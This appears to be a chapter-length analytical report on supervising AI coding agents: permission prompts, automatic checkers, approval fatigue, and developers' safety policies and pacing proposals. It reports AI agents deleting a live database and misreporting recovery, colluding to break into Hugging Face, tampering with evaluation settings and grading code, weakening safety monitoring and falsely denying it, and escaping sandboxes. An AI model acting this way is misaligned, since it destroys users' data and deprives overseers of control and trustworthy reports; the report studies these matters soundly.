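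Much of this depends on public crash reports. Since 2021 federal regulators have required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, and Waymo publishes further data, so researchers can check its claims and critics can look for cities where it does worse. The data cover hundreds of millions of miles, enough to detect differences that the hospital trials of closer supervision had far too few patients to find. But a company can't collect driverless miles until it removes the driver, so its first decision to do so always rests on tests with someone still in the car and on its own judgment of the results.

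## Coding agents and the move from human approval to automatic checks

Waymo spent years testing before it could take the driver out of its cars, and in California it needed several permits. But a programmer can stop supervising a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software, by changing a setting. When asked to fix a login page, for example, the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands to test the result. It often works with the programmer's access, so it may also be able to delete a live database or publish private code.

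For a long time, the main safeguard was a person who approved risky actions one at a time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic checkers that make most of these decisions instead.

### Permission prompts and modes

Before an agent runs a command that could change something, the program pauses and shows the user the command in a permission prompt. The user can refuse it, allow it, or allow it and create an allow-rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. Users can also write allow-rules themselves, for example to let the agent run the project's tests whenever it needs to.

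Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Investigate and propose a plan, which the user approves or rejects |
| Auto | Whatever the automatic checker lets through |
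| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

On ten Cate's scale, Manual mode is close to level 2, direct supervision, and bypassing permissions is close to level 4. Auto mode does not fit the scale well, because another AI model, rather than a person, examines each risky action beforehand.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the checker works. Reading files and editing those in the project folder need no check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go through a quick first pass that blocks when in doubt. If the first pass flags an action, the checker examines it again with more reasoning and blocks or allows it. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into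 a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

### What a prompt costs

Answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds, but the agent stops until someone does, so a user in Manual mode can't start a long task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a reason for the new mode.

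Anthropic reported in a separate study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the agent asked for approval 20 times an hour and each answer took 15 seconds (both made-up figures), answering would take 100 minutes a week. Even more time could be lost while the agent waits for answers. An agent that stops for approval a minute after its user leaves for an hour's lunch does nothing for the other 59 minutes, and a user with several agents may leave one waiting while dealing with another.

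### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

These two percentages are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a fully attentive user might also approve 97% of them. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because the plan is dangerous.

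By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed every command that started a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

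OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person had set up a standing approval for launching a second agent with no checks.

Users also loosen supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February before auto mode existed, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

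Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, much as an attending does with a competent resident. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor safeguard against the worst mistakes. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a database before anyone notices. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger, though some of the corrections may have been.

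The comparison is also between different people. It covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Some of the extra freedom may have been justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concluded that agents could handle more autonomy than people gave them. However, the success rate measures how often an agent finishes difficult tasks, and an agent can finish more of them while still occasionally deleting something that matters.

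### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how much attention people pay to permission prompts. The testers used a coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. The researchers then compared the testers' decisions with the automatic checker's on the same commands.

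The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the checker stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the checker's rate did not change with session length. This drop is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every tester faced a command they should have refused.

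The table also indicates that these testers would have added little to the checker. Requiring both the testers and the checker to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the checker missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

In the cost model from the first section, supervision prevents an expected loss of c·p·L per act. With the testers' catch rate and the section's other numbers, that comes to

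0.136 × 0.01 × $20,000 ≈ $27,

compared with a supervision cost of $40. Even society as a whole would do better to drop this kind of supervision. At the 5% catch rate of the longer sessions, it would prevent a loss of only $10.

The $40 was meant for something like a senior doctor's time, and a click costs much less. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time at $90 an hour, or 25 cents, and one command in 10,000 would cause a $20,000 loss. The average loss would then be $2 per command. Approval by these testers would save about 27 cents of that, barely more than the 25 cents it costs, while the checker would save $1.78. Whether habitual approval is worth its cost depends heavily on the assumptions, but the checker prevents six and a half times as much loss however likely or large the loss is.

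### Careful reviewers and harder cases

Anthropic designed the comparison and had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode the default. The gap is too large for chance to explain, but the figures may not apply to people at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose and were paid to get through a session. A programmer who knows that a database holds the company's customer records has more reason to read a command that mentions it, and is better able to judge the command. But programmers at work also have deadlines, and they answer prompts for months. Their catch rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

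A more important limitation is that the study compared the checker with people who click approve out of habit. Someone who reads every command before a change to a live system might stop nearly all the dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such people and should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The dangerous commands in the study were also obvious. Real ones often come from what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, when an agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it moved to delete shared copies of code on a server when the user may have meant only the local ones. In March Anthropic tried the checker on 52 real overeager actions from its staff's sessions, and the checker missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate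 could be from about 9 to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. A trainee can make the same mistake by treating a supervisor's on-the-spot permission for one task as permission for a similar task later.

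We can't use these 52 actions to compare people with the checker on subtle cases. They all came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. The checker has also changed since, and a later version might do better or worse on the same set.

The checker could have been stricter. Its quick first pass missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions in the test, but it also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second pass cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, more than double. Few users would tolerate an agent that wrongly stops at one action in twelve, and some would go back to bypassing the checks. Accepting more misses to avoid those false alarms was partly a commercial choice.

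Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The difference supports the experiment's result, but people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. If the safety systems flagged many auto-mode sessions in which the checker had already stopped the agent, that alone would lower the harmful share in auto mode.

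Outside firms working with Anthropic also attacked the checker, and it stopped most of their attempts. These tests mainly covered deliberate attacks, so they provide less evidence about an agent that misunderstands its user.

Anthropic also reported that among business customers that had adopted auto mode, the people using it produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposals to add new code to a project. Teams that chose auto mode may have already been more enthusiastic about agents, or had work that suited them better. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software, and someone still has to review them. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, for example, let agents work in auto mode and have engineers review the finished code. That review can catch a badly written function, but it happens too late to stop an agent from deleting something while it works.

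### OpenAI's and other companies' modes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage the agent can do. In the default mode that Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside these limits. Full Access mode removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

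In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers the requests to leave the sandbox. The limits of the sandbox stay the same, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, and only the reviewer changes. OpenAI gave an illustration from its own use of Codex:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
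| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

A person would have had to answer 720 prompts in the default mode and three with Auto-review. Most of the 10,000 actions needed no judgment because the sandbox limited what they could do.

The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of made-up overeager actions. The figure in Anthropic's experiment was 89%, but the companies used different tests, so the two figures can't be used to rank the products. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. If users approve almost everything out of habit, the 99.1% is evidence that Auto-review will seldom annoy them, but little evidence about whether its approvals are right.

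OpenAI disclosed that its testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands. It also warned that Auto-review would not protect against a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

Amazon told The Stack that its agent, Kiro, requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise. After an accident described below, the software company Replit said in 2025 that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with its agent without letting it change their code.

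### From opt-in to default

Anthropic moved from an experimental option to a near-universal default in about eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March | Auto mode becomes available to Team customers who switch it on |
| Early June | Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft can switch it on |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
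| Late October | It starts to become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans |
| By late November | It is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The March date comes from Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), and the June one from a similar bulletin, Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic left large business customers until last to give their administrators time to review the change. In August it said it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. Administrators can still turn auto mode off for everyone in their organisation. Individual users who had chosen another default kept it, although the program could ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

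Anthropic had a commercial reason for the change. It sells models that can work for hours, and they are much less useful if they stop every few minutes. In August it also stopped charging subscribers for the checker's extra computing, so they had one less reason not to use it.

In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake cannot reach anything important. In its August announcement, it recommended personal review only for high-stakes changes to live systems. By then it had much better evidence, so it had some grounds for relaxing the advice.

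The default now extends to other apps, but all the published figures are about Claude Code, as Anthropic noted when it announced the extension. A checker that recognises dangerous shell commands may be worse at recognising a damaging email or calendar change, and the people who use those apps may be less able to spot the error themselves. English hospitals took a similar risk when they moved physician associates into new kinds of work.

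The product has become stricter in some ways and looser in others. Auto mode ignores a user's broad allow-rules, so the checker examines the Python commands that half of users had allowed automatically. Auto mode's default list of blocked actions has also grown far beyond the twenty or so rules of March. But the March version shut down an agent running with no user present if the checker kept blocking it, whereas the current documentation says the agent continues without running the blocked action.

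Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. In February, Anthropic had called such questions an important kind of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The checker was meant to replace the user's answers to permission prompts, so it doesn't make up for the questions the agent no longer asks.

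### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes, and despite instructions to do nothing without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

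The account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The AI Incident Database also lists the incident on its *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database, so it depended on the agent following instructions. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and make changes easier to undo, neither of which depends on a person noticing a bad command in time.

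Amazon's cases are harder to establish because the company disputes much of the reporting. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four employees, reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. It lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It attributed the interruption to user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected.

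Kiro may have taken the damaging action even if Amazon's explanation is correct. If it did, it was entrusted with live systems without anyone deciding that it should be. It would have had the engineer's access, including access the engineer was not supposed to have. Amazon is right that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with that access.

Amazon's leaders set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, Engadget reported. The company also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and January 2026. No one has shown that either policy caused an outage, but both gave engineers less reason to take their time checking the AI's work.

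In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, including one that stopped customers from buying anything for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal page. If this account is right, the agent did not act on its own, and the failure was that a person trusted it too readily.

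Reports that Amazon had restored human sign-off are partly true:

- **Confirmed:** after the December incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It did not specify who counts as a peer, The Stack noted.
- **Disputed:** *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, cited a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's technology. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not, and publicly called reports of new approval rules for AI-assisted work false.
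- **Reported from internal documents:** for 90 days, engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which relied on Business Insider.

The 90-day rule and Amazon's denial can both be accurate if the rule covered all changes, whoever or whatever wrote them. Treadwell also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the site. Amazon therefore put people back in the process in at least one place, but to review a few consequential changes rather than to approve every command.

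### A lower gate or a better judge

Anthropic's move to auto mode can be read as replacing a poor check with a better one. The old arrangement required a person to approve each risky action, but for many users the approval had become a formality, like the Navy's paperwork for expired certificates. A quarter of sessions had no approval at all, so switching them to auto mode means more supervision. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks.

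The experiment supports this reading even if agents now do more work. The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, and the checker let through 11%. An agent would therefore have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode for the same number to get through, and nothing suggests that the change has increased agents' workload that much.

The other interpretation is that Anthropic lowered its requirements for letting the agent act without human approval. It tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and by that standard the change was not premature. But Anthropic chose the standard, ran most of the tests and made the decision. The standard is also low. If a hospital found that attending surgeons usually weren't paying attention, people would expect it to fix the supervision, not use the finding to justify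 letting residents operate alone.

Changing the default also moved users who had never touched the setting out of Manual mode, including people who read every prompt. The program notifies them of the change and lets them switch back with one key press. Many will stay with the new default anyway, and those who used to catch more than about 90% of dangerous commands are now less safe.

Anthropic could have tried to improve human approval instead. People may well pay more attention when an agent asks rarely and about something important, and the high rejection rate for plans is some evidence of this. OpenAI's sandbox removes more than nine-tenths of the decisions before a person or model has to judge them, and the checker's cautious first pass could select which of the rest a person sees. The experiment did not test that arrangement. Its testers saw the dangerous command among dozens of harmless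 ones, so a person who saw only the doubtful cases could probably add more than the six extra catches.

Using one checker for everyone also creates a new danger, because if it wrongly approves a command, it may do so in every session where that command comes up, until Anthropic finds the flaw. Tired programmers overlook different things, so one may refuse a command that another approves. But Anthropic can correct a flaw in the checker for all users at once, while no employer can correct lapses in attention across its whole staff that way.

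The first reading seems right for most of what programmers were doing in 2026, and the second for careful review of systems where mistakes have serious consequences. The current defaults reflect this difference only slightly. Anthropic's special configuration for American health-privacy law still starts in Manual mode, but staff at organisations that use it can switch to auto mode or turn the checks off.

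## AI developers' own limits on releasing and using stronger agents

Before a programmer can choose how closely to watch a coding agent, its developer must decide to release it. The leading developers publish safety policies that govern that decision. These policies name dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and set out the tests and safeguards required before the company releases a model or uses it widely itself. Each developer writes its own policy, judges its own compliance, and stands to earn revenue if it finds that it has complied.

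OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Republic Airways wanted similar control over how its co-pilots qualified, but under its plan outside examiners would still have conducted the official flight tests.

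### How competition entered the policies

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about its rivals. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first have to meet four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
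- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause has some logic for misuse, since OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing criminals who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model. But a rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into a computer on their own initiative, and two companies with such agents are more dangerous than one. OpenAI could hardly ever meet the third condition for that kind of risk if it applied the condition honestly.

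The Federal Aviation Administration told Republic that it had no legal authority to consider a pilot shortage. OpenAI, by contrast, allows itself to lower its standard in response to competition, though it promises to acknowledge this publicly, which is better than lowering the standard without saying so.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original September 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved away from that promise. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, risk reports, and outside review of those reports. The commitments related to competitors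 are in an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, one of their original goals was to create urgency, because a company that had promised not to train a stronger model without certain safeguards would hurry to build them. This works only if the staff believe that the company would stop training rather than rewrite the promise when the deadline comes.

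*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. The Navy's expired certificates support the first point, since a requirement that nobody enforces mainly produces paperwork. But New York's hospitals ignored the limits on residents' hours for nine years, and the state could eventually enforce those limits because they were still in effect. Staff and critics can't hold a company to a promise it has withdrawn.

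Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The thresholds are part of a voluntary policy, so Anthropic could change them without a regulator's approval.

### When OpenAI's agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers and retrieved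 private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

A rule about release could not have prevented this, because the agents were still being tested. The incident also casts doubt on the tests. The captain of flight 3407 had concealed failed tests from his employer, but he could not change how the examiners marked them. If agents can find out how a developer scores a test, or alter its settings, a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

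Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

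Anthropic's automatic checker made a similar mistake when it treated a user's approval of one action as permission for another. The mistake is more serious when it affects monitoring, because a developer that relies on monitoring to make a strong agent acceptable may not notice that the agent has weakened that monitoring. The false denial is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since outsiders would know much less without them. But the number of cases is a poor measure of how often its agents misbehave, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI runs, how closely it watches them and what it decides to publish. A company that monitors its agents more closely will therefore seem to have worse agents.

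OpenAI's thresholds triggered some action in August. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High for hacking, but OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* identified the new model as Astra. It cited the rating and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for the company to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

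OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The policy allows the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the launch does not prove that OpenAI broke its rules. But OpenAI began selling the model little more than three weeks after announcing the new measures, and it decided for itself that they were enough.

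### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February report, it argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, including one that Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than its best released model. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

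METR's best guess in October was that "low" was the right risk rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

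In medicine, a supervisor gives a resident more freedom as the resident becomes more capable. METR, by contrast, was reassured mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so its agreement gives little support for trusting stronger models. Anthropic could deserve the low rating for July and still have no good case for trusting the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access, to check safety practices and commitments. METR's next reviews, published on 5 November, drew on much more non-public material, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

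With this better access, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing the information could intensify the race, but it also means that competition limits what the public can check.

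Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to the companies, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges the social ties, but they have not obviously made its reviews flattering, since all of them contain findings that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid. The lack of authority is a more serious weakness, because METR can only publish its opinion, whereas California's motor vehicle department could take Waymo's cars off the freeways.

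### Models held back from release

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills wrote that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

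The sources were unnamed, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a journalist, so the article does not show what most of the staff think. It is still evidence of restraint, since each company had a product it could presumably have sold. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its August risk report argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. An internal agent may work on the company's own code, security and research, where it could weaken the safeguards on its successors. A developer that withholds a model from customers gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one, so it has less reason to be cautious about internal use. Outsiders are also less likely to notice internal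 use.

On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model internally to improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that he had previously called for 60 days. Outsiders with access to the company's records could easily check a fixed wait, but two weeks is useful only if staff spend it testing the model and can extend it when they find a problem. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

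### A shared limit

A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised with staff the idea of a joint voluntary pause. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits in November, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

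Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first word that actually came next, p₂ to the second and so on, then over N words

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. (Models actually predict pieces of words.) Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

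OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers set a limit at every fall of 0.05, they would reach a new one about every 27 months at the old rate and about every four months at the new rate, which would leave them only about four months to improve their monitoring each time. They would also need to agree on a common test text, because rivals cannot measure their models on OpenAI's private code.

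On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

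Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 for overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
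- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **It could push developers towards riskier methods.** If only pretraining has a limit, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

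Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitoring may also hide that ability in a test, and Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had already shown signs of concealing their reasoning. Kaplan argued for limits that would cover reinforcement learning, even though Anthropic sells models that depend heavily on it.

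### Competition against reputation, staff and customers

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose that two developers each have a model ready. Waiting for better safeguards would cost a developer $300 million in postponed sales, plus $700 million in customers who move to the rival if the rival does not wait. Releasing now adds $2 billion to the expected damage from accidents, of which the developer would bear 30%, or $600 million. These are the results for one developer:

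| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | −$300 million | −$1,000 million |
| **Developer releases now** | +$100 million | −$600 million |

The developer is $400 million better off releasing now, whatever the rival does. Yet if both release, each loses $600 million, twice what it would lose if both waited. A shared promise does not solve this by itself, because each developer gains by breaking it. The promise holds only if breaking it costs a developer more than $400 million in fines, lost customers, departing staff or a damaged reputation. The OpenAI proposal has no fines, and the White House Accord that developers signed in September is voluntary too.

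People who expect competition to weaken the promises can point to OpenAI's clause about rivals, Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 commitment and the cut from 60 days to 14. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a "reality check" for OpenAI on how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree. In the example, if even one developer refuses to wait, waiting puts the others at a disadvantage.

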